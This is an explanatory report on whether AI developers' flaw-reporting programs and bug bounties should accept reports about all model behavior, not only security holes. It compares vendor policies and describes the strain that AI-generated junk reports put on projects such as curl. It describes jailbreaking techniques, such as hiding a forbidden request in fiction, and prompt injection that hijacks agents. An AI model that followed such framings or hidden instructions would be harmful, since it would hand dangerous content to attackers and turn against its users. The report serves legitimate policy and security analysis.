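# Objections to Flaw-Reporting Programs That Cover All AI Model Behavior

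## What broad-scope flaw reporting would change

Broad-scope flaw reporting is a proposal that AI developers accept reports from outsiders about anything harmful or unintended their systems do, not only about security weaknesses. It borrows from software companies, which for about thirty years have accepted reports of security holes from outside researchers, fixed the holes and then told the public. Some AI researchers want companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to handle a chatbot's dangerous advice or a hiring model's bias in much the same way. AI developers and security practitioners have raised objections, most of which start from a difference between software bugs and model behavior.

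### How a software bug travels from finder to public

Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular photo viewer runs hidden code when someone opens a specially made image file, which an attacker could use to take over a computer. If the researcher publishes the flaw immediately, attackers learn of it as soon as the company that could fix it does, but if the researcher keeps quiet, it stays unfixed. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher first tells the company (the "vendor") privately, so that it can prepare a fix before the public learns of the problem.

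*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) describes the usual steps. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The researcher sends a short description and a proof of concept, here the image file itself, through a channel that the vendor has published. The vendor replies, ideally within two to three business days. Staff then triage the report, checking whether it is real, new and serious, and send it to those who can act on it. Engineers write a fix, let the researcher test it, and search the rest of the code for bugs of the same kind. The bug gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalog that gives each known vulnerability its own identifier. Finally, the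 vendor and the researcher agree on a date and publish what the bug is, which versions have it, how to get the fix and who found it.

The secrecy is temporary, and the agencies are wary of extending it. An attacker may find the same bug independently during a long embargo, and each additional party who knows about it may leak it.

A vendor that expects such reports usually sets up a disclosure program, which gives outsiders a way to report problems under written rules. Most programs also promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. The rules include a scope, which lists the systems and problem types for which the vendor accepts reports. A bug bounty is a disclosure program that also pays for valid reports. CISA and its partners suggest that vendors consider payment but don't require it. They urge vendors to set the widest scope possible, by which they mean the systems and testing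 methods open to researchers. Their guidance deals throughout with weaknesses in software, hardware and configuration, so it doesn't directly support either side on whether a vendor should accept reports about a model's outputs.

### Vulnerabilities, flaws, hazards and incidents

A security vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, by reading what should be private, changing what should stay fixed, or knocking the system offline. The CVE catalog uses a definition of this kind, which appears in *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the vulnerability database run by NIST, the US standards institute.

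A flaw is much broader. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the most developed proposal for a common reporting form, essentially defines it as a condition or behavior of an AI system that violates an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone attacks the system. The earlier *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) tied the word more closely to what the maker has written down, defining a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's defined intent and scope.

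The other two terms concern harm. The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), however, counts near misses as incidents, and the paper notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

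Four invented cases show where the terms come apart.

If a coding error in a chat service lets an intruder read other customers' conversations, any security team would want it reported. The error is a security vulnerability because it breaks confidentiality, and it is therefore also a flaw, since flaws include vulnerabilities. It is a hazard until someone exploits it, and the resulting data theft is an incident.

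A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for making a poison. No data has leaked, no file has changed and the service is still running, so it is hard to point to a vulnerability under the CVE definition. If the developer's policy forbids such answers, the jailbreak is clearly a flaw. But a company may release a raw model without safeguards for others to build on, and the same answer from that model may not violate any policy. Cattell and colleagues give the sparse documentation of a model from the French developer Mistral as an example of this.

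Suppose a hiring model rates women below equally qualified men. This is not a security vulnerability, because no one attacked or broke into the system. It is a flaw if the vendor promised equal treatment, or if equal treatment is considered an implicit policy of any hiring tool. If applicants lose jobs because of the scores, in breach of labor law, it is also an incident. It is still unclear how large a gap must be before it counts, because no real model will match a demographic split exactly.

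*A false medical answer.* A chatbot gives the wrong dose for a common drug. This is the hardest of the four cases to classify, because people expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues draw a comparison with spam filters, whose makers learn little from one missed email but a lot from a repeatable way of getting mail past the filter. They add that some errors are unacceptable even once. The wrong dose could therefore be a data point within the normal error rate or evidence of a flaw. If a patient took it and fell ill, it is an incident either way.

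A program that accepts only security vulnerabilities would take the first of these reports and could turn away the other three.

### A separate process for flaws

Cattell, who works with the hacker community AI Village, and Ghosh and Kaffee, of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, thought ordinary vulnerability disclosure fits models badly, so they did not propose simply opening the existing channels to everything. A claim about a model often needs statistics, because a few bad outputs may be due to chance or selective reporting. Most consumer models run on the vendor's servers, so users cannot see which version they are using, and outsiders cannot reproduce a problem after the vendor fixes it. The fix may also involve retraining the model or redefining its purpose, rather than shipping a patch as a software vendor would.

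They propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a parallel process in which each system has its own rulebook, an extended model card. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The extended version would state the system's intent, with measurable targets, and its scope, including known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within the next year. One sample target for a malware detector is a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for each large customer. A reporter would then have to show that the system's outputs violate the card.

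If the hiring model's vendor promises in the model card that equally qualified men and women will get equal scores, a reporter could challenge this by submitting several hundred pairs of applications, identical except for the name, with the scores they received. The vendor first checks that the samples produce those scores, then decides whether the result violates its promise. It may reply that the pairs are a skewed sample and that its complete records show no gap. In ordinary disclosure, the reporter could then only dispute this publicly. Under Cattell and colleagues' scheme, the reporter could appeal to an independent adjudication panel, which could ask for the vendor's records and examine them without necessarily showing them to the reporter. The vendor would no longer make the final decision on whether a flaw exists, which Cattell and colleagues call a significant departure from the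 way vendors assign CVE numbers.

The third component is automated verification. Software would rerun the submitted samples and, once the vendor accepts the report, add them to the vendor's test set. It would repeat the test on later versions of the model, because a problem that disappears in one version can return in the next.

The scheme's weak point is that the vendor writes the model card, and a vague card leaves little to violate. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for, say, medical questions, that use would come into scope even if the vendor never listed it. They leave the threshold open and concede that no standard for model cards exists yet. They also expect reporters and vendors to settle most cases directly, keeping the panel's workload light. That expectation comes from experience with CVE, where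 the disputes are about code, and it is much less certain to hold for disputes about political slant or demographic bias.

### One form for every flaw

Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 reporting systems from the reporter's perspective, mostly as the systems stood between July 2025 and January 2026. They looked at forms from OpenAI (two), Anthropic and Google, forms from coordinating bodies such as CISA and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and several incident databases. The forms had little in common, and their length ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine provided a route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations.

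The security forms at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted only vulnerabilities, although OpenAI had a second form for content that breaks its rules. The systems that accepted the widest range of flaws were mainly databases and reporting frameworks, whose operators can record a flaw but cannot repair someone else's model. A researcher could therefore report a flaw that isn't a vulnerability fairly easily and still not reach anyone able to act on it.

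FLARE-AI, the form that the team built in response, accepts every flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident. To keep that from producing an undifferentiated heap, it opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material? (A yes stops the ordinary submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.)

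The first two answers sort what remains into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards, and determine which further questions the reporter sees. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The sorting is imprecise because Longpre and colleagues define hazard and vulnerability identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguish them only by which profession uses each term. Their definition of vulnerability is also much looser than the CVE definition. A jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone, but that a criminal could use, would presumably be classed as a vulnerability.

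After completing the form, the reporter can download the report without sending it, or send it in one step to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. The system suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. Sending one report to several recipients matters for transferable flaws, which appear in the models of several developers, because the finder currently has to fill in a separate form for each company. The software stores no reports by default, and the reporter decides who receives them.

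Between June and August 2025, the team showed prototypes to 49 experts at 32 organizations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta; 14 were academics; others came from bug bounty platforms, coordinating bodies and incident databases. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted machine-readable files, standard categories of harm, and enough detail to triage a report and pass it to the right internal team. The form has an optional field for the prompts, settings and outputs a recipient needs to reproduce the flaw. Developers explained that a report needs more than the model's name, since the same model may behave differently through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Academics pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation can look trivial in one conversation and become serious across millions, and the form now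 has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

The 49 were asked about fields, wording, order and delivery. They were not asked whether a developer should accept every kind of flaw, so they should not be counted as supporters of broad scope. Several organizations have agreed to connect to the routing system, which is a more tangible sign of interest. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the form increases the number of reports or speeds up triage.

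### The case for it, and the objections

Supporters of broad scope point out that many of the worst things an AI system can do involve no break-in, so even a well-run channel for security vulnerabilities will miss them. Developers cannot foresee every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model, and outsiders bring languages, professions and circumstances that an internal team lacks. A narrow scope also makes people who find a flaw decide whether it qualifies before anyone at the company has looked, and those who guess wrong may give up. Longpre and colleagues met researchers who did not know that reporting channels existed, and they partly blame this confusion for the many jailbreaks that people simply post on social media. They also found little evidence that reports made to one company reach competitors whose models may share the flaw. As precedent, they cite studies of ordinary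 software that found outside disclosure improved security and led vendors to release patches sooner.

Broad-scope flaw reporting faces six objections. Developers can usually fix a software bug outright, but they can often only make a bad model behavior rarer. An open invitation could bring a flood of poor reports, and security researchers in the FLARE-AI consultation warned of near-copies of one flaw with slightly altered prompts. Triage could take far more work than it does for code, because the same prompt may produce a bad output once and then a normal one. A report containing a working jailbreak is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. Coordination may be pointless for jailbreaks that are already public. Finally, some security practitioners fear that if every bad answer counts as a vulnerability, the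 term will no longer help defenders decide what to repair first.

These objections apply to different activities. A developer can receive reports of a flaw, pay for them, or share them with other companies and the public, and current programs already treat these separately. When Google announced a dedicated bounty program for its AI products in October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that the company would not pay for jailbreaks under the program but still encouraged people to report them. OpenAI (2026) pays for certain safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, but leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns. One of these, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biological safety questions in a set.

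Sharing a report is also a separate decision from accepting it. Under OpenAI's (2025) policy on security vulnerabilities, the company keeps a report confidential between itself and "relevant partners" until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, then works out a disclosure date with the reporter. The policy excludes jailbreaks and false answers, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels. A company that worries about leaks has a reason not to forward dangerous prompts, but it can still read them. If it worries that rewards will attract junk reports, it can accept reports without paying for them. The work of triage is harder to avoid, because somebody has to check a report even if the company neither pays for it nor shares it with competitors.

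## Why developers leave model behavior out of their programs

OpenAI and Google keep jailbreaks out of their public bounty programs. The usual defense of this practice is that bounties suit problems engineers can fix once, but most unwanted model behavior cannot be fixed that way, so reports of it belong in another channel.

Suppose the maker of the photo viewer pays $5,000 for the image file that runs hidden code. Engineers correct the faulty lines, which stops every other file that relied on them, and the next person to report the bug gets nothing. Suppose instead that a chatbot developer pays $5,000 for a prompt that extracts poison instructions by asking for them as dialogue in a play. The developer trains the model to refuse it. A week later, one person gets the same instructions by asking for a film script and another by asking for a poem, and both want $5,000. The developer could keep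 paying for years and still have a model that gives out the instructions.

Developers' own rules give some reason to doubt that a bounty needs a discrete fix and that model behavior lacks one. If both claims were true, they would justify leaving model behavior out of these programs.

### What 264 vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study, covers 264 companies, from model developers to sellers of data science software. The researchers identified the companies using lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner, then looked for each company's reporting rules on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies. The other 168 had a policy of some kind, though 21 of these offered little more than a contact address.

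Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The team cut the relevant passages into 422 units of one idea each and labeled every unit by its content, such as an accepted problem or a justification for an exclusion. Two of the researchers labeled the same 100 units independently and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance). One of them then labeled the rest. The passages yielded 140 statements that put some type of AI problem in or out of scope. These are the counts for seven of the 18 types:

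| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false answers) | 1 | 6 |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

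Vendors almost always accept problems that break a familiar security goal. For the types that Piao and colleagues define by such goals, the table has 29 acceptances and 3 exclusions. For the types that concern what a model writes, it has 25 acceptances and 25 exclusions.

The numbers are small and support only limited conclusions about the industry. The sample of 264 vendors contained eleven statements about jailbreaks, so nearly all the vendors said nothing about them. That silence doesn't mean they refuse such reports. For example, the policy of Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention AI vulnerabilities, yet the company had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Ten vendors ran private programs whose scope outsiders could not see. The row for harmful output combines offensive text with output that endangers other software, so some of its ten acceptances may have little to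 do with content.

Still, the near-even split on harmful output counts against the view that such reports can't fit into a security program. Skyscanner, a travel search company, supplied a sample query for people testing its AI for bias. The rules were also changing. In 2024, thirteen vendors added AI vulnerabilities to what they accept, and some vendors introduced specific payments for problems such as bias. The Brazilian bank Nubank described its exclusion of language-model applications as temporary.

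### The reasons vendors give

Vendors that excluded something often explained why, and the missing fix was the least common of the main explanations:

- Eight vendors pointed to a lack of demonstrable impact. The work-management company Asana, for example, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- Seven said that the model was behaving as expected.
- Five said that they could not reproduce such problems reliably.
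- Four considered the risk low. GitHub accepted it as a trade-off between security and usability.
- Two said that they could not patch the problem. One was OpenAI, which wrote that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

The most common reason, that model behavior has no security impact, is also the most circular, because it only restates the program's scope. That scope may be a fair choice for a security team, but it doesn't explain why the company should not hear about, for example, a hiring model that underrates women, which affects them considerably even though it has no security impact. Amazon was more candid. It described hallucinations as possibly a matter of responsible AI use, with no clear effect on application security for the company to verify.

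"Expected behavior" is a similarly incomplete reason for leaving a flaw out. A developer may well expect a chatbot to get some drug doses wrong, but those errors could still harm patients. The low-risk reason is sound when a chatbot swears but much weaker when it gives medical advice.

In the table, vendors accepted prompt injection ten times and excluded it four times, but they excluded jailbreaks far more often than they accepted them. The lack of a fix doesn't explain this difference, because engineers can't remove either problem by correcting a few lines of code. Both come from how a trained model responds to text. A more plausible explanation is that prompt injection has an obvious victim, the user whose assistant obeys a stranger, while a jailbreak gives the person typing what they asked for.

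### Google pays for some problems it cannot fix

Google has made this distinction for several years. Its first criteria for AI bug reports sent complaints about copyrighted material in AI output to a separate channel (Google, 2023). By March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered AI products in detail and included the phrase that Piao and colleagues used as their title. Google explained that a security vulnerability requires a fix, but abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so it would often keep the feature and add protections against large-scale exploitation.

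Google's argument is nearly the same as the objection that problems in model behavior have no discrete fix. But Google made it in the rules of a program that paid up to $13,337 for abuse risks, so it evidently did not think a bounty requires such a fix.

Google, for example, would reward someone who reported a technique for manipulating a Google Maps listing's rating with many fake reviews that its systems failed to detect, but not someone who only pointed out a business with suspicious ratings. Google can't eliminate fake reviews, but it can learn from a new method of getting them past its defenses, and there are far fewer methods than fake reviews. Under the same rule, a chatbot developer would reject a report of a single bad answer and reward a report of a method that repeatedly defeats the safeguards.

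Google excluded "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session" from its program, and named jailbreaks and hallucinations as examples. Piao and colleagues quote Google as rejecting jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because complete mitigation may be infeasible.

The own-session test comes from account security, where the concern is that one customer will get into another's account. It works well for prompt injection but poorly for two of the four hypothetical cases. The patient who asks about a dose is in his own session and has attacked nobody, but he may still end up in hospital. The person who extracts a poison recipe is also in her own session, but the victim would be someone else, who may never have used the product.

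In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a dedicated program, announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Two of the company's security managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards had not always been clear, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Base rewards go up to $20,000, and bonuses for quality and novelty can raise them to $30,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains that the program covers attacks that alter a victim's account, leak sensitive data or steal model parameters. It excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues", a loose term for a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions.

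Google's program excludes prompt injection but still pays for some of its results. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant alter the victim's data can qualify, because eligibility depends on the damage rather than the technique. A jailbreak that produces forbidden text cannot qualify this way. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same exclusions for jailbreaks and hallucinations and argues that Google should at least pay when the text is dangerous.

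Google said it "cares deeply" about the excluded problems but considered a reward program the wrong format for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. People can report these problems through each product's feedback function, with details such as the model and the context.

### OpenAI's test of a discrete remedy

OpenAI has gone further toward accepting model behavior. Its Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, mostly concerns agents, AI systems that act for a user by browsing the web or handling email. OpenAI pays if an attacker's text reliably takes over someone's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and of other harmful actions if the reporter can show that the harm is plausible and material. Two other categories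 cover leaks of proprietary information and ways around account bans or controls on automation.

A report outside these categories may still earn a reward if it shows a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This makes the argument about fixes a written condition of payment. OpenAI does not impose that condition on the listed agent problems, although hijacking an agent involves model behavior as much as a jailbreak does. In practice, OpenAI asks for a clean fix in less familiar cases but pays for some behavior without one when there is a clear victim.

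The wrong drug dose shows how hard the condition is to apply. The path to harm is direct. A reporter might suggest that the chatbot look up doses in a drug reference before answering, a fix that seems discrete. OpenAI might reply that the error is one of thousands and that only better training will reduce them. Both could be right, and the reporter would struggle to argue the point because an outsider sees the model's answers but not the filters, instructions and training behind them. The forum post calls the standard vague, which seems fair.

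OpenAI's examples of the jailbreaks it excludes are mild: a model that uses rude language, or one that returns information anyone could find with a search engine. Few people would want OpenAI to pay bounties for those. Dangerous jailbreaks are more difficult cases. OpenAI pays for some of them in private campaigns, where it limits the reports it might have to pay for by choosing the subject and the testers beforehand.

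OpenAI has since expanded its security work with outside researchers. In November 2026, it raised its bug bounty rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws and planned a new AI-powered security sprint, as Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic pays for some of the reports that Google and OpenAI keep out of their public programs. According to the forum post, it offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreak techniques that work across a set of harmful biological questions, though only to people it has accepted or invited. The bounty tests its Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that screen what users send and what the model writes. Anthropic can act on these reports by retraining a filter that missed a technique, even though it may not be able to fix the model's underlying weakness.

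In May 2025 Anthropic also announced a form that anyone could use to report universal jailbreaks. The company promised to contact successful submitters within seven days but did not explicitly offer to pay them.

Piao and colleagues, whose data run to August 2025, list Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Google among nine "active supporters" of AI reports, meaning vendors that encourage such reports and explain which ones they want. Active supporters can still have long lists of exclusions. Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities and revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the sample, mainly to refine how it evaluates and prices reports. Meta excluded problems that people cannot reproduce consistently.

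### Are jailbreaks unlimited in number?

A stronger version of the argument is that possible jailbreaks are infinite, so a developer who paid for them one at a time would never finish. The premise is true for practical purposes. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different 100-word prompts. Almost all of them are gibberish, but if even a tiny fraction defeat the safeguards, nobody will ever list all of those.

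An attacker could also make endless image files that trigger the photo viewer's bug, each with a different picture, but the vendor would count them all as one bug. A few underlying weaknesses can therefore account for an unlimited number of harmful inputs. The important question is whether jailbreaks can be grouped in the same way.

Developers can, to some extent, use a single report to defend against a whole class of prompts. For example, a play, a film script and a poem can all hide a forbidden request inside fiction. A developer can generate thousands of variations, train the model to refuse them, and train a classifier to catch those it still answers. The developer can also keep the examples to test later versions of the model, much as Cattell and colleagues proposed for their automated verification.

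But the comparison with software is limited, because a fix to a language model is harder to verify. An engineer can find the faulty lines that all the image files exploit and check that the correction stops every one of them. Nobody can do that with much confidence for a language model. A developer who has trained against fictional framing can measure how often new examples succeed, and may find that they now rarely do, but can't show that none will. It is also unclear where one class ends and the next begins. If somebody gets through with a song lyric, a bounty program would have to decide, with money at stake, whether that is a new technique or a variation on the old one.

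It is more accurate to say that no one can verify that a fix for model behavior is complete than to say that no fix exists. This is an obstacle to paying a set price for each finding. Google's example of fake reviews and Anthropic's list of questions are two ways of working around it, because both reward a method with broad effect instead of one more successful prompt.

The forum post argues that paying for reports of hallucinations makes little sense while they are common. It says developers should start paying once hallucinations become so rare that internal tests no longer turn up new ones, because each new example then gives the developer new information. By that reasoning, a type of flaw can become suitable for a bounty as models improve, even if nobody ever finds a discrete fix for it.

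### The harm that narrow programs miss

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They linked 320 incidents through 2024 to vendors in their sample. Of these, 41% involved what they call content safety (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation). About 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. OpenAI was the company named most often in the misinformation cases, with 26% of company mentions, while its rules at the time placed such issues "strictly out of scope".

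Supporters of broader programs can reasonably cite this gap, but the evidence is limited. Content safety accounts for a large share of the recorded incidents, but not a majority. The database also relies heavily on press coverage and public submissions, and the press is more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive answer than a data leak that a company fixes quietly. The figures also don't show that a reporting program would have prevented any of the incidents.

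They do undermine the idea that problems without a security impact are too minor to need a reporting channel. Piao and colleagues are cautious about what vendors owe the public. They point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting an abusive letter, and suggest that AI has mainly raised expectations about preventing harm. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because an AI model can also write the letter.

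### Receiving reports without paying for each one

Piao and colleagues, who documented the gap, recommend that vendors at least track content problems through dedicated safety channels and usage monitoring, and share data that would let outside researchers study the harm. They do not ask vendors to add these problems to their bounties.

Developers have a sensible reason to handle content problems this way. A security engineer can often judge a data leak from one good report, but a political slant or a habit of flattering users may become visible only when staff compare thousands of conversations. No single report then contains the discovery, so it would be arbitrary to pay whoever happened to send the one that made the pattern clear.

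However, this is a reason to want more reports. Staff can't find a trend in complaints they never receive, and they may find the wrong one if all the complaints come from the same sort of user. The channel also matters, because a feedback button reaches people who use the product, but a woman whom a hiring model has scored too low probably never sees its interface. A researcher with several hundred paired job applications needs to send a file and discuss it with someone, which a feedback button doesn't allow.

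Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI, GitHub and the model developer Cohere, that kept AI issues out of their reward programs but directed people to an alternative such as a web form or a safety email address. None of these channels paid for reports, and the researchers could not tell which department reads them.

The lack of a discrete fix is therefore mainly an argument about payment. It is a strong argument against a standing offer of a fixed sum for every prompt that works, but a weaker one against rewarding techniques that defeat a safeguard across many requests, as Anthropic already does. It gives developers little reason to refuse reports, because a developer that can't fix a problem may still be able to warn users, restrict a feature or delay the next model until the problem is rarer.

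The vendor and the finder normally publish a flaw when a fix is ready, but a flaw that only becomes rarer never reaches that point. They would need another trigger for publication, such as an agreed failure rate or a fixed date. OpenAI's policy for security vulnerabilities already allows for something similar, because it accepts a sufficient mitigation in place of a fix.

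## Would open programs be flooded with poor reports?

A developer that invites reports of every kind of flaw may receive more reports than its staff can read. Critics of broad scope expect it to attract wrong, trivial or duplicate reports, especially now that AI can write a plausible one in seconds. They fear that these would crowd out the valid reports.

A wider program can leave a company aware of fewer real flaws, even when outsiders report more of them. Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week. If it receives 20, of which three are real, it finds all three. If a wider program brings in 100, of which five are real, the team has to pick 20 without knowing which are good, and on average it finds one real flaw.

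### Why people send reports they have not checked

Sending a report to a bug bounty pays when

p × R > c

where p is the chance of a reward, R is its size and c is the cost of writing the report. With a $250 reward and a 1% chance, any report that costs less than $2.50 to write is worth sending. For someone who values their time at $15 an hour, that is ten minutes' work. Few people could write a convincing report about unfamiliar code in ten minutes, but a language model can do it in one, and its user can then ask for a hundred more.

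The sender has no reason to count what the report costs the company. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, built an economic model of this problem. Bounty hunters in the model divide their time between looking for possible vulnerabilities and checking whether they are real. A hunter's gain is

b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

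Here b is the average bounty, D(t) is the number of possible vulnerabilities the hunter finds in t hours, Φ is the fraction of them that are real, v is the number of hours she spends checking them, and W is what an hour of her time is worth. In the formula, checking only lowers the hunter's payoff. If she finds 100 possible vulnerabilities and 20 are real, she earns 20 bounties whether she reports all 100 or removes the 80 false ones first. Her best choice is therefore not to check at all, however large the bounty. A higher bounty makes hunters search for longer, which produces more real and false reports, and the company has to sort them.

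Laszka and colleagues then calculated how much three policies would improve the company's position in two versions of the example, one where all hunters are good at checking and one where some are much worse at it.

| Policy | Gain if all check well | Gain if some check badly |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reports only from hunters with a high share of valid ones | 70% | 31% |
| Limit how many reports each hunter can send | 55% | 13% |
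| Deduct a sum from a hunter's pay for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

Deductions work best with a mixed group of hunters because each can decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas a required success rate holds everyone to the same standard. Limiting the number of reports is the riskiest policy because a badly set limit discourages valid reports and can leave the company worse off than having no policy. The percentages depend on numbers chosen for the example, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the percentages themselves.

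Some practical evidence suggests that such rules help. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others, reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it acted against them. The figure was around 25% after it introduced limits and minimum success rates.

The model doesn't cover duplicate reports, and it assumes that the company can process any number of reports at the same cost each. It therefore can't explain how poor reports delay good ones, although it does explain why poor reports arrive.

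### Curl's bounty and what followed

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019, at roughly $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. *curl bug-bounty stats*, by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, gives an early total of 477 reports, of which the team confirmed 73, or about 15%.

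In 2025 that share fell below 5%. By July about a fifth of submissions were "AI slop", language model text describing imaginary bugs, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Others were probably AI-written too, but less obviously so. The program was receiving only about two reports a week at the time, but even that can exhaust a small team when each false report may take hours of careful reading to disprove. People still had a considerable incentive to submit, since a 5% chance of the smallest reward was worth $25.

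Stenberg first tried less drastic remedies. He asked reporters to disclose whether they had used AI. LWN reported that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

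The number of reports soon dropped substantially. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, and Stenberg acknowledged that this might explain part of the drop. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

Then quality recovered. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the confirmed share back at 15–16%, while reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate. When someone asked what the project had done differently, Stenberg answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In terms of the model, Φ had risen, because hunters' AI tools were finding real problems more often, even if hunters checked no more than before. Stopping payment may have kept some of the worst reports away, but it can't explain the whole recovery.

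Even after the reports improved, their volume was a problem. By late spring curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July to recover. The backlog it feared did not arrive in August. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. By October, however, he was again describing an avalanche. Curl now asks people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly so that more volunteers can share the work, even though this gives attackers earlier notice.

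In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. As Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five. Another 36 described ordinary bugs, three described things that were not bugs at all, and one proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. Earlier in the year, about 43% of all vulnerability reports to curl had described ordinary bugs.

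The 36 ordinary bugs would count as poor reports in a program for vulnerabilities, but not in one for all defects. Laszka and colleagues count out-of-scope reports as invalid, so a wider scope would automatically make some invalid reports valid. It wouldn't reduce the work, though, because somebody still has to read the reports and fix the bugs.

### Apple's cap and Google's freeze

In June 2026, Apple responded to a surge in AI-generated findings by capping the number of security bug reports each researcher can have open, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Anyone who reaches the cap faces a 30-day wait, though researchers can ask for a higher limit.

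The cap soon delayed the report of a real flaw. Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, said that ChatGPT had helped it identify more than 50 possible problems in macOS within three weeks. According to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026), one of them could let an attacker read protected data or create files with full administrator rights on Macs that used an old password setting for screen sharing. Bynario initially could not report it because the company had reached its limit. Apple later contacted Bynario and investigated, and its advisory for the fix credits Bynario's founder and two other researchers. TechSpot reported that the delayed findings included an exploit worth up to $200,000 on the black market.

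This fits the problem with limits that the model predicts. A cap on the number of reports restricts a company with 50 good findings as much as a person with 50 invented ones. But the case isn't direct evidence that junk reports hide good ones, because Apple's remedy caused the delay. Apple makes the more direct claim in its bounty rules, where it says that investigating unproven AI reports can keep its engineers from dealing quickly with serious problems.

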